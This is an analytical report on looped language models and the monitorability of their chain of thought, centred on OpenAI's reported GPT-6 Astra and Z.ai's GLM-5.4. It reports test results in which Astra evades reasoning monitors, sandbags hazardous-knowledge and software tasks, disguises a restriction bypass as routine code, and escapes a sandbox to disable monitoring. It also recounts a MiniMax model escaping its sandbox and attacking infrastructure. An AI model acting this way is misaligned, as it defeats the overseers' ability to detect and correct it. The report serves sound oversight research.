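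These few papers don't show a clear divide in attention to safety between companies and universities, or between countries. The company-led Ouro paper discusses safety much more than the university paper on training-free looping does. A paper's purpose seems to matter more than where it comes from. The Google DeepMind team that proposed opaque serial depth set out to study oversight, as did Dilgren and Wiegreffe in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) deals with auditing the vectors. Little in the methods papers suggests that this work has changed how latent-reasoning models are designed.

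ByteDance's release of Ouro did make one such study possible. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, from the University of Illinois, describes itself as the first systematic evaluation of its kind. The researchers used Ouro because it was the only open model family they knew of that reasoned well and could run with different numbers of loops. They gave the models a hint containing the correct answer, told them not to mention it, and had a monitor check whether the chain of thought revealed that they had used it. When the researchers raised the number of loops from four to eight, the smaller model's monitorability fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science problems. It fell less on engineering problems and stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks.

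Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although differences in training make that comparison less certain. The drop within Ouro is better controlled, but it comes from running a small model at twice the depth it was trained for. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on a closed frontier model because they can't change its number of loops or read its full chain of thought.

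## OpenAI's adoption of recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

If monitoring deters any developer from switching to latent reasoning, it should deter OpenAI. Yet in September 2026 the press reported that OpenAI had looped part of GPT-6 Astra. How much this weakens the claim that monitoring is a deterrent depends on how far OpenAI went and why it stopped there.

### The report and OpenAI's reply

The technology news site The Information first reported Astra's use of recurrent depth at the start of September, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. Kahn (2026) later wrote in Fortune, in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, that OpenAI had used the method for part of the model's architecture. He said it can make a model much more efficient by reducing the computing power each prompt needs. Looping through layers adds computation, so any saving would have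 to come from using a smaller model or writing less text.

The Information reported that the loss of visible reasoning wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra, but that people inside OpenAI and elsewhere worried about developers taking the technique further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X within hours that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He also conceded that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

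His statement doesn't mention loops, and neither does the training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he would neither confirm nor deny the reporting. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) still described Astra as "reportedly" a looped transformer.

| Statement about Astra | Where it comes from |
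|---|---|
| Part of its architecture uses recurrent depth | The Information, citing an unnamed person, and Kahn |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki, in public |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | Kahn's account of what Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said |
| It is harder to monitor than its predecessor | OpenAI's own tests |
| The architecture caused little of that decline | OpenAI staff, in public |

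Pachocki's figure limits the total depth but not the number of loops. Suppose GPT-4 had 100 layers. Astra could have 200 separate layers, 100 layers that run twice, or 50 that run four times. A monitor would face about the same problem in each case, but OpenAI could increase the depth further more easily with the looped designs. The figure also doesn't establish whether vectors carry over from one token to the next.

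Two other OpenAI researchers addressed that possibility in general terms. Micah Carroll denied that OpenAI was using "neuralese", an informal term for extended reasoning in vectors. Tomek Korbak wrote that the day a leading laboratory trained a recurrent language model at frontier scale would be one of the darkest days of the current AI era, and that "this day is not today". If The Information was right about recurrent depth, Korbak must have meant something stronger by "recurrent", probably a model that can keep reasoning in vectors indefinitely.

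Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. OpenAI reported Astra's monitorability in unusual detail. But the position paper also asked developers to document their decisions about architectures that threaten monitorability, and Pachocki's single figure falls well short of that.

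### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its standard monitorability evaluations. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the monitor, and saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything the agent wrote. Longer reasoning gives a monitor more evidence, so OpenAI plotted the scores against reasoning length.

The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths when given only the chain of thought, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. It also did worse on Astra at most lengths when given everything, but it did better on Astra when given only the actions.

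Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. At medium reasoning effort, its chains of thought were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly so. When Astra wrote more, the gap largely closed in three tests but not in two others, one on destructive actions and one on whether a patient's opinion swayed the model's answer to a health question. In the health test, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons Astra gave in its chain of thought looked independent of the opinion.

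Astra also tended to describe its misbehaviour in milder terms than Sol did. When it got around a restriction in an impossible coding task, it often presented the workaround as ordinary code modularisation, whereas Sol more openly called it a bypass.

The improvement in action monitoring is less reassuring than it sounds. In one sabotage test, the monitor caught Astra more often than Sol because Astra was worse at hiding the leak. Both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually put them in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used acrostics, image metadata and captions. OpenAI says Astra had no less intent than Sol to hide the leak.

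OpenAI then tested what Astra could do when it had a reason to evade monitors. On CoT-Control, which tests whether a model can shape its reasoning on request, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. At that length Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, Astra had to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse" while thinking about anything else. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly. The question needs only recall, so this isn't evidence of long hidden reasoning, but the text would have given a monitor no useful information.

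Other tests gave Astra a forbidden task and looked at whether a monitor noticed:

| Test | Monitor that saw only the chain of thought | Monitor that also saw actions |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging OpenAI's internal services while doing a coding task | Astra evaded it far more often than Sol did | Astra almost never evaded a monitor built for the test |
| Escaping a sandbox and disabling a monitoring process | Astra evaded it, especially at low reasoning effort | Astra never evaded it |
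| Attacking a planted target after learning that a monitor was reading its reasoning | Caught far fewer attacks than the 100% it caught without the warning | Caught every attack |
| Deliberately failing questions on hazardous knowledge and hiding it | Caught under 11%, compared with nearly 100% for Sol | OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none, for either model |
| Deliberately failing software tasks and hiding it | Caught none | OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% |

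OpenAI instructed Astra to attack the planted target because it rarely did so on its own. When researchers told Astra that a monitor existed, without telling it to evade the monitor, it wrote much less. Some of its successful attacks at the highest reasoning effort contained no chain of thought.

Action monitoring was good at detecting plainly forbidden acts but bad at detecting deliberately wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Even in the sabotage test, Astra sometimes avoided triggering OpenAI's highest-priority production alert, which pages the security team.

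OpenAI got its most encouraging result from tasks that need long reasoning. It asked Astra to solve a hard maths problem in secret while writing software, and to hide the answer in the code. Each problem normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected it. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

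In the terms Korbak and colleagues used in 2025, Astra's propensity to think aloud has weakened considerably, but the necessity remains on long problems. This is expected of a model with a small recurrent loop or none, and is hard to reconcile with extensive latent reasoning. However, the monitor was instructed to look for unrelated maths, which is easier to spot than a plan it has no description of.

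### How much Astra can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem Astra can solve without writing any reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon, which is how long a human would take on problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Astra's time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also had little time and could not complete tests of Astra as an agent. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely, and says reliable measurement will need new and longer tasks. Even the lowest estimate is more than double Sol's horizon.

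The horizon could still grow eightfold with only a small increase in depth, because a better-trained model may do more with each step or use a shortcut that skips most of them. A monitor therefore can't tell from the limit Pachocki gave how much reasoning Astra can do without writing it out.

AISI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models, though generally understandable. AISI intended to monitor summaries of this reasoning in its cyber evaluations, but up to 80% of them were missing from the API on long simulated cyberattacks.

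### The November study

OpenAI returned to the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November. Pachocki is one of its authors, as is Korbak, who had left the company by then. The researchers studied how four factors affect two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

**Pretraining.** Before a model learns to reason, it learns to predict ordinary text. Perplexity measures how well it does this:

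perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity is 4, as though it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI found that lower perplexity goes with stronger reasoning without a chain of thought, and draganover gathered further evidence for the same relationship. This is awkward for safety, because lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pretraining.

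Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without chain of thought. draganover cites the looping reported in Astra as an example of a change that can add to the effect of lower perplexity.

Reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. In March, OpenAI reported that this control fell with further reinforcement learning, and offered the reassurance that heavy training makes reasoning hard to manipulate. After Astra's release, Korbak said that its control had risen over the course of reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models. OpenAI's reassurance therefore no longer holds for Astra, its flagship model.

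**Model-generated data.** Training on text written by other models, as in distillation, can also increase control.

OpenAI calls the two measures "imperfect proxies". No-CoT capability measures what a model could do without writing out its reasoning, but the model may still write it out. Controllability measures whether a model can follow instructions about its reasoning, which is different from hiding a plan of its own. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

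Direct tests of monitorability also have a weakness. When OpenAI researchers asked Astra to be more or less monitorable on impossible coding tasks, it could become less monitorable but not more. A model might therefore have some ability to mislead its developer by appearing easy to monitor in tests. The proxies help because they measure what a model could do if it tried, although a model could also underperform on them.

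The two proxies led OpenAI to expect that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. This supports Pachocki's claim that architecture isn't the only cause of the decline. It also qualifies Korbak's September statement attributing Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence and not to architecture changes. Two months later, both men co-authored a study that lists architecture among the causes of better silent reasoning. The positions are compatible if Astra's loop contributed only a little to the decline.

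### The argument over Astra

Many of the harshest criticisms came before OpenAI had explained anything. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that Astra "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He understood from The Information's story that the looping was limited, but he was more concerned that OpenAI would scale it up until the model did almost all its reasoning in vectors. His colleagues had recently relied heavily on chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that kind of evidence would then be mostly lost.

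Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, argued that OpenAI could push the technique further, massively increasing the recurrence and destroying CoT monitorability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the story was true, the company seemed to be breaking one of the industry's few red lines.

Pachocki's figure eased some of the concern. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had called the news "very bad if true" and afterwards wrote that the architecture was less bad than he had assumed. But the figure describes OpenAI's present models, and Greenblatt and Shlegeris were worried about the next ones. OpenAI could address their worry by committing to a maximum depth. Its existing promise to limit the decline in monitoring allows an exception if the company finds new ways to show that a model is aligned.

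Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that the looping was small but doubted that capability explained the rest of the decline. Given Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes, and he called the unexplained remainder "dark matter". The lowest outside estimate, eight minutes, falls within his range, so there may be no gap to explain. The more likely estimates are roughly two to eight times what he would have expected. He suggested that the loop, indirect pressure on the chain of thought or some other change in training might explain the difference.

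Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which blurs the boundary between reasoning and output. Second, models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining makes them more capable without written reasoning. The first reason resembles the indirect pressure Mowshowitz suspected, so the two accounts are more similar than they seemed in the argument.

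If looping caused much of the decline, OpenAI could remove the loops from its next model. If better pretraining caused it, removing the loops would help little, and every developer that trains a more capable model will face the same problem. Mowshowitz called the second possibility the worst case for that reason.

OpenAI staff disagreed about how much value to place on a readable chain of thought (CoT). Achiam argued that CoT monitoring had always been too fragile to serve as a backstop for long-term safety, and that keeping the CoT legible should not become a principle. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure was no reason to break it early with nothing to replace it. If people who share Achiam's view influence architecture decisions, OpenAI may value its monitors less than its spending suggests.

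Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, quotes Pachocki's promise that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but Pachocki made no similar promise about recurrent depth.

### Other closed developers

As of December 2026, none of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appears to have publicly stated a company position on recurrent depth or said whether its flagship models loop.

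Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, came closest to giving the company's view, though he was speaking for himself. He was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but thought the risk of a slide towards many loops seemed "super bad". He wrote that losing the chain of thought would be a major tragedy. His colleagues devised opaque serial depth, so the company can measure how much opaque serial computation a loop would add. The DiffusionGemma results suggest that it is also willing to release a small model with an unusual architecture and study the consequences.

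Anthropic's position is less clear. According to draganover, both Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing moving beyond CoT monitoring. That could mean adding other methods or preparing to do without readable chains of thought, and only the second would make latent reasoning more attractive.

Meta's work on Coconut shows that the company has had researchers who could build latent-reasoning models, but not that it plans to sell one. There is even less evidence about xAI.

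Companies have commercial reasons for this silence. Achiam argued that publishing frontier methods speeds their spread, and a company that found looping useful would have little reason to tell its competitors. So nobody outside these four companies can tell whether concern for monitoring has kept them from looping or whether they have already started doing it.

### What the case shows about the switching cost

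OpenAI's public statements suggest that it valued chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, which doesn't fit the simplest explanation for its choice, that it believed it had little to lose. In August, OpenAI described expanding its CoT monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. On the day of The Information's report, it promised further monitoring for Astra, as Gizmodo noted.

But OpenAI may have given up little ability to monitor Astra's reasoning by adopting recurrent depth. Its staff say the architecture did little harm, and the hidden-maths test suggests that Astra still has to write out its reasoning on long problems. If the staff are right, the decision does not show whether OpenAI would accept a serious loss of monitoring.

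Alternatively, OpenAI may have expected a real loss and decided that the gains outweighed it. The Information reported that the technique improved Astra's performance, and Kahn noted that customers were complaining about the cost of frontier models. OpenAI has shown that lower monitorability alone won't stop a release. It released Astra knowing that monitorability had fallen substantially, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that this model is better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests. But these decisions were about whole models, so they provide little evidence of how OpenAI weighed the loop.

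The monitors may also be becoming less useful, which would make it easier for other benefits to outweigh any loss of monitoring. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI test in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. It missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. In this test, the reasoning seems to have persuaded the monitor not to flag some violations, contrary to the usual finding that seeing the reasoning helps. AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots, so the result may not hold for a different monitor. The number of records is also unpublished.

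The explanation most favourable to the deterrent is that concern for monitoring limited how much looping OpenAI used. Its researchers told the press this, and Astra's reported depth is consistent with it. But a company with no interest in monitoring might have stopped at the same point for technical reasons. Google found diminishing returns from extra depth in its looping experiments, and the Ouro team cut back its loops because training was unstable.

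On present evidence, the last explanation seems somewhat more likely than the others, because OpenAI's public commitments and its staff's alarm at the story both suggest that the company cares about the limit. But this explanation relies heavily on OpenAI's word. Whichever explanation is right, if The Information's report is accurate, CoT monitoring did not stop OpenAI from using some looping. OpenAI is the first developer reported to use looping in a flagship model.

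Some evidence that OpenAI probably already has could distinguish the explanations:

| Evidence | If OpenAI had little to lose | If the gains outweighed the loss | If the loss limited the looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of trial models with more loops | Gains ran out near the chosen depth | Gains ran out near the chosen depth | Performance was still improving when OpenAI stopped |
| Monitorability of those trial models | Looping made little difference | It fell clearly, and OpenAI went ahead | It fell clearly beyond the chosen depth |
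| Depth of later models | Rises as engineering allows | Rises when the gains are large enough | Stays near the limit even if competitors go further |

The trial models would be the best evidence, because they could show whether OpenAI gave up performance to protect its monitors. To measure how much harm the loop did, OpenAI could also train two models that differ only in whether they loop, then compare their no-CoT horizons and how often monitors catch them. A check that needs less compute would use the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT horizon in OpenAI's earlier models. If Astra's horizon is much longer than its perplexity predicts, something other than better pretraining contributed, and the loop would be a likely cause.

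OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its models from inside the company, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on the assessment, they can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Evaluators who see the source code should be able to tell how many times Astra loops and whether it passes vectors from one token to the next. Apollo, which is sending six people for four months, will examine whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

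No assessor's task is specifically to explain why OpenAI chose its architecture. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and a loop count could easily qualify as confidential. Apollo can say how such a removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This may be a problem here, because the reason for stopping at a given depth may exist mainly in the memories of those who made the decision.

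## Z.ai's looped GLM-5.4 and other followers

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November 2026, about twelve weeks after The Information reported that OpenAI had looped part of Astra. Unlike OpenAI, Z.ai advertised its loop and explained how it works, calling GLM-5.4 its first flagship with a "Loop Transformer" architecture. Outsiders therefore know much more about GLM-5.4's design than about Astra's, though nearly all of that information comes from Z.ai.

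### Turning GLM-5 into a looped model

Z.ai started from GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model it released in February. According to the model card for *GLM-5*, the model has 744 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens of text. Z.ai then continued training it with 28 layers from the middle of the stack running twice, according to 송 (2026), *즈푸 GLM-5.4, 7,500억 파라미터로 2조~3조급 성능 주장…수치는 30B 모델뿐*, which draws on The Decoder's coverage.

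SemiAnalysis lists 78 layers for GLM-5.2, a later model in the same family. If GLM-5 has the same number, each token in GLM-5.4 goes through 78 + 28 = 106 layers, 36% more than without the loop. Opaque serial depth should rise by about the same proportion. At one step per layer, a plan that takes 10,000 dependent steps would need about 128 tokens in the original model and 94 in the looped one. The loop is modest, so the model still has to write out any long chain of reasoning.

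Simply running the layers twice doesn't work. Z.ai found that if each pass overwrites the vectors, the numbers in them grow sharply, and the later layers receive values outside the range they saw in training. Z.ai therefore added gates, which control how much of the new result to let through for each token and each pass. In simplified form,

*x* ← *x* + *g* × (*F*(*x*) − *x*)

where *x* is the vector, *F*(*x*) is the output of the repeated layers and *g* is the gate. Suppose one number in the vector is 2 and the layers would change it to 6. A gate of 0.25 changes it to 3, and a gate of 1 lets the whole change through. Chen and colleagues used a similar rule to loop finished models without training, but with a fixed step size. In GLM-5.4, the step size varies. Z.ai says the model builds up context cautiously in the first pass and writes its changes in full in the second, and that the first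 pass does more on difficult tokens.

A second pass also produces a second set of cached values. Storing both sets would double the cache for the 28 repeated layers, making the whole cache 36% larger if every layer stores the same amount. GLM-5.4 instead shares one cache between the passes and stores extra second-pass values only for a small window of recent tokens, so the extra memory stays small even when the model processes a million tokens.

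The cache sharing proposed for Huginn makes opaque depth grow with every token, and GLM-5.4's would do the same if the first pass read values that the second pass had stored for earlier tokens. Each token could then add 28 layers to a chain of reasoning that never goes through the text, or 28,000 layers over 1,000 tokens. 송's description suggests that this doesn't happen. If the second pass keeps its own values in the small window, the shared values presumably come from the first pass, and the depth stays at 106 layers regardless of response length. Outsiders could confirm this from the model's code.

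Z.ai also saved computation on attention, the step in which a layer draws on earlier tokens. In GLM-5.2, a small indexer picks the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant, and the layer uses only those. With a million tokens of context, that is about one in 490. GLM-5.4's second pass reuses the first pass's list, and Z.ai says the results are almost the same as with separate lists.

GLM-5.2 already shared lists of selected tokens between neighbouring layers, with one layer in four running the indexer and the next three reusing its list. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, explains that layers sharing a list still do their own calculations with the selected tokens. GLM-5.4's second pass can therefore interpret a distant passage differently from the first, but it can't use one that the indexer left out.

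### The test on smaller models

Z.ai tried the looped design at four sizes, from 1 billion parameters to the full 750 billion. All the scores it published at launch came from two models with 30 billion parameters each, one looped and one not, that shared the large base model's architecture. The looped model received about 10% more training compute.

| Test | Ordinary model | Looped model | Change in response length |
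|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 19.2 | 30.4 | −2% |
| GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science) | 47.6 | 56.3 | −11.7% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 40.3 | 47.7 | – |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | – | Just over 3 points higher | −14.9% |
| IFBench (following instructions) | – | Just over 3 points higher | – |

These gains are large for 10% more training compute. As in the Ouro and German experiments, reasoning improved more than knowledge. OhmyNews' *카파시의 질문 "검색하는 AI는 아무것도 쌓지 않는다"* quotes Z.ai as saying that memory tasks benefit from more parameters and reasoning tasks from more effective computation.

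The AIME25 result should be read with some caution. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three or four more correct answers per attempt at the whole set. The starting score is also low compared with the 51.3 that Alibaba's much smaller Qwen3-4B scored on the same competition in the Ouro paper's tests. Z.ai's test models had probably received less training than a finished reasoning model, and a fully trained model might gain less from looping.

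Z.ai's looped model also does more computation per token when it runs. *Closing the Loop*, a study from October 2026, compared a looped model with an ordinary one that had 2.7 times as many parameters and needed the same computing power to run. The looped model came within about a point of the larger one on maths and reading comprehension but trailed it on knowledge and common sense. The larger model also took less computing power to train. The study concludes that looping makes better use of parameters but not of training compute. Z.ai's test supports only the conclusion about parameters, because it didn't include an ordinary model that needed the same computing power to run.

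Z.ai attributes the shorter responses to some of the reasoning moving from the output tokens into the loop. It presents this as an efficiency gain, but this is the effect that worries people who rely on CoT monitoring. Responses shortened least on AIME25, which probably requires the longest reasoning of the three tests with published lengths. If the 30-billion-parameter model loops the same share of its layers as GLM-5.4, it performs 1.36 × 0.98 = 1.33 times as many sequential steps on AIME25 as the ordinary model. A monitor would have almost as much text to read, but each token would have more unseen computation behind it.

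GLM-5.4 itself can write a great deal. Xataka reports that on KingBench 4, an early independent test, it used about 15 times as many tokens as Google's Gemini 4 Neon and took 431 minutes, compared with Gemini's 109. Z.ai names excessively long reasoning as the model's main weakness, though it says the repeated checking improves accuracy. These results don't contradict the test on smaller models, which compared a looped model with an unlooped version of itself, but they do mean that GLM-5.4 will probably give a monitor plenty of text to read.

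Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 without publishing full benchmark results. It claimed that the 750-billion-parameter model performed like one with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but iXBT's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* (2026) noted that nobody could yet check this independently. The loop alone seems unlikely to explain such a large gain. It adds 36% more layer runs, whereas the looped model in *Closing the Loop* needed as much computation as a model 2.7 times its size and still trailed it on some tasks. If the claim holds, better data or training probably contributed, or Z.ai compared GLM-5.4 with large models that were not very efficient.

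### Converting a model or training one from scratch

Z.ai says it converted an existing model because looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones on the same compute budget. This is an obstacle to deeper loops because, if a developer can only add a loop late in training, the model has already learned most of what it knows as an ordinary transformer.

Other researchers disagree about whether the obstacle is permanent. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that using extra training compute to add parameters usually works better than using it to add loops, but claim to have overcome this with Loopie, a pair of open-source models from IQuest Research that substantially outperformed ordinary models trained with the same compute. The larger has 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token, and both run only two loops. The developers made this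 comparison themselves, on models a small fraction of GLM-5.4's size, so it doesn't refute Z.ai, but it makes it seem more likely that the right methods could solve the problem.

*UpLoop* (2026) describes a compromise in which the researchers first trained a shallow model, which takes less compute, and then used the compute this saved to run its layers repeatedly later in training. The process took no more compute in total than training an ordinary model, and results improved at all three sizes they tried. To check whether the second pass did useful work, they blocked its access to the relevant value in the prompt. Compared with blocking an irrelevant value, this lowered accuracy on maths and code tests by 8.6 points in a 760-million-parameter model and by 14.5 points in a 1.3-billion-parameter one. The second pass was therefore using the prompt, at least in small models.

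Researchers outside Z.ai have also converted a model successfully. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B on another 100 billion tokens, with and without an added loop. The loop added only 0.42% more parameters and improved the model's predictions in all 11 types of text tested. The looped version reached the ordinary version's final level after 66 to 78 billion tokens. Training on fewer tokens doesn't necessarily save compute, because the loop increases the compute needed for each token. If that increase is more than about half, the looped version saves no compute even where it learned fastest.

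*Closing the Loop* also describes converting Qwen3-1.7B into a looped model. Repeating the layers unchanged failed, as it did at Z.ai. The researchers fixed this by using a single learned number to mix the token's original vector back in at every step, and by changing how they trained the model to stop looping. After both versions received the same extra training, the looped one beat the original on most tests.

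These studies make Z.ai's basic claim more believable, and they suggest that any developer with a good ordinary model could add a loop without paying for a new pretraining run. But they used different fixes on small models, so they don't show that Z.ai's method works as well at 750 billion parameters as the company says.

### Why a follower might want a loop

Looping let Z.ai improve a model it had already trained while it prepared a larger one. Z.ai had already improved the same family through fine-tuning alone, with no change of architecture, when it made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

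Looping also saves memory. A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, including those that a given token doesn't use. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.4 needs about 750 gigabytes, compared with 2,000 to 3,000 for the larger models it supposedly matches. If it does match them, it delivers the same performance on fewer chips, which is particularly useful for customers who want to run it on their own servers.

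It is less clear that looping makes GLM-5.4 cheaper to serve than GLM-5.3. With 36% more layer runs per token and responses 2% to 15% shorter, each answer would take 16% to 33% more layer runs. Z.ai has still kept the price the same, which IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* lists as 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens. Z.ai may have saved money elsewhere or accepted a lower margin. In the switching inequality, *S* is positive only if the alternative to a loop is a much larger model.

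Limited access to chips might be another reason. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese developer MiniMax says its biggest constraint in building its M4 model was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processors (Mediasat, *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia*, 2026). Z.ai has trained some of its models on Huawei chips (Global Times, *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*), so it presumably faces some of the same constraints.

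But the hardware doesn't clearly favour looping, which saves memory by using more computing power. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has half the high-bandwidth memory of Nvidia's GB300 but only 13% of its computing power, so compared with the Nvidia chip it lacks computing power more than memory. The chip also usually has to fetch the weights of the repeated layers twice, so looping saves space in memory without reducing the amount of data fetched.

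MiniMax dealt with the memory shortage differently. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them per token, and its new attention design makes the cache four times smaller. Other software moves most of the cache from the chip's memory to ordinary solid-state drives. MiniMax reports eight times the output speed of its previous attention design. A chip shortage gives developers a reason to economise but doesn't determine how they do it. In its reported explanations for the loop, Z.ai cites capability per parameter and doesn't mention chips.

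### Safety checks and the missing weights

None of the accounts of GLM-5.4's launch mentions a test of monitorability or any comment by Z.ai on the subject. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai's team is studying adaptive computation, which would give harder tasks more loops, and that the company's next, much larger model will have more parameters and deeper computation. When the API opened, Z.ai promoted "scaling loop" as a way to raise the limit on the model's intelligence.

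Z.ai's current loop may be similar in size to OpenAI's, but only OpenAI has given monitoring as a reason to stop. An adaptive loop would also be harder for outsiders to assess, because its depth would vary with the task. A monitor would have the least text per unit of computation on the hardest problems, where the safety argument for written reasoning is supposed to be strongest.

Z.ai linked GLM-5.4's release to safety in general. On 23 November, it opened the model to all subscribers of its coding service and on other companies' coding platforms. 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reported that the API would follow after a safety assessment and that Z.ai planned to release the weights "responsibly". The API opened on 2 December. The same day, Multiverse Computing (2026), a Spanish company that compresses AI models, began offering GLM-5.4 through its own API under an early-access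 agreement. Multiverse didn't say in its announcement whether it holds the weights. Z.ai had set no date for releasing them to the public, and IT之家's report of the API announcement didn't mention them.

Z.ai says it will publish the weights once it has finished "safety hardening", but it hasn't explained what that involves. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported in August that Z.ai had used the two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights to assess the model's safety, because of its advanced cybersecurity abilities. The hardening of GLM-5.4 is therefore probably meant to prevent misuse, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Even thorough hardening of this kind might not test whether the loop makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Xataka also suggests a commercial motive for the delay, since anyone who wants to use GLM-5.4 in the meantime has to pay.

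Followers face risks besides misuse. MiniMax disclosed that during M4's development, the model chained together several previously unknown software flaws, escaped its sandbox and attacked MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax responded by reducing some of the public model's cybersecurity abilities and planning a separate edition for approved research institutions. In its account, Mediasat doesn't say how the company detected the attack or whether anyone read the model's reasoning. But after such an incident, a company can clearly use a readable record of what its agents were trying to do. The value of monitoring, *M*, may therefore be rising for Chinese open-weight developers just as some start to consider loops.

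Once the weights are available, researchers will be able to study looping in a far larger model than Ouro. They could compare GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4 on OpenAI's published monitorability tests. But GLM-5.4 also differs in other ways, such as its ability to process images, so a fall in monitorability wouldn't necessarily come from the loop. Z.ai's pair of 30-billion-parameter models would allow a cleaner comparison, if the company released them.

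### What other followers have released

Z.ai calls GLM-5.4 its first looped flagship, while some coverage goes further and describes it as the first large model of its kind. The table shows what is known about other open-weight and fast-follower developers.

| Developer | Model | Looped or latent design |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | 28 layers run twice |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3-Flash | None described |
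| IQuest Research | Loopie | Two loops, in two fairly small models |
| ByteDance | Ouro | Up to four loops, in small research models |
| ByteDance | Commercial models | Unclear |
| MiniMax | M4 | None described |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 Pro | None described |
| DeepSeek | V4 | Four parallel streams of vectors, but no loop described |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | Unclear, though opaque depth has risen |
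| Alibaba | Qwen4 | Unclear |
| Meituan, Tencent, Mistral | Current flagships | Unclear |

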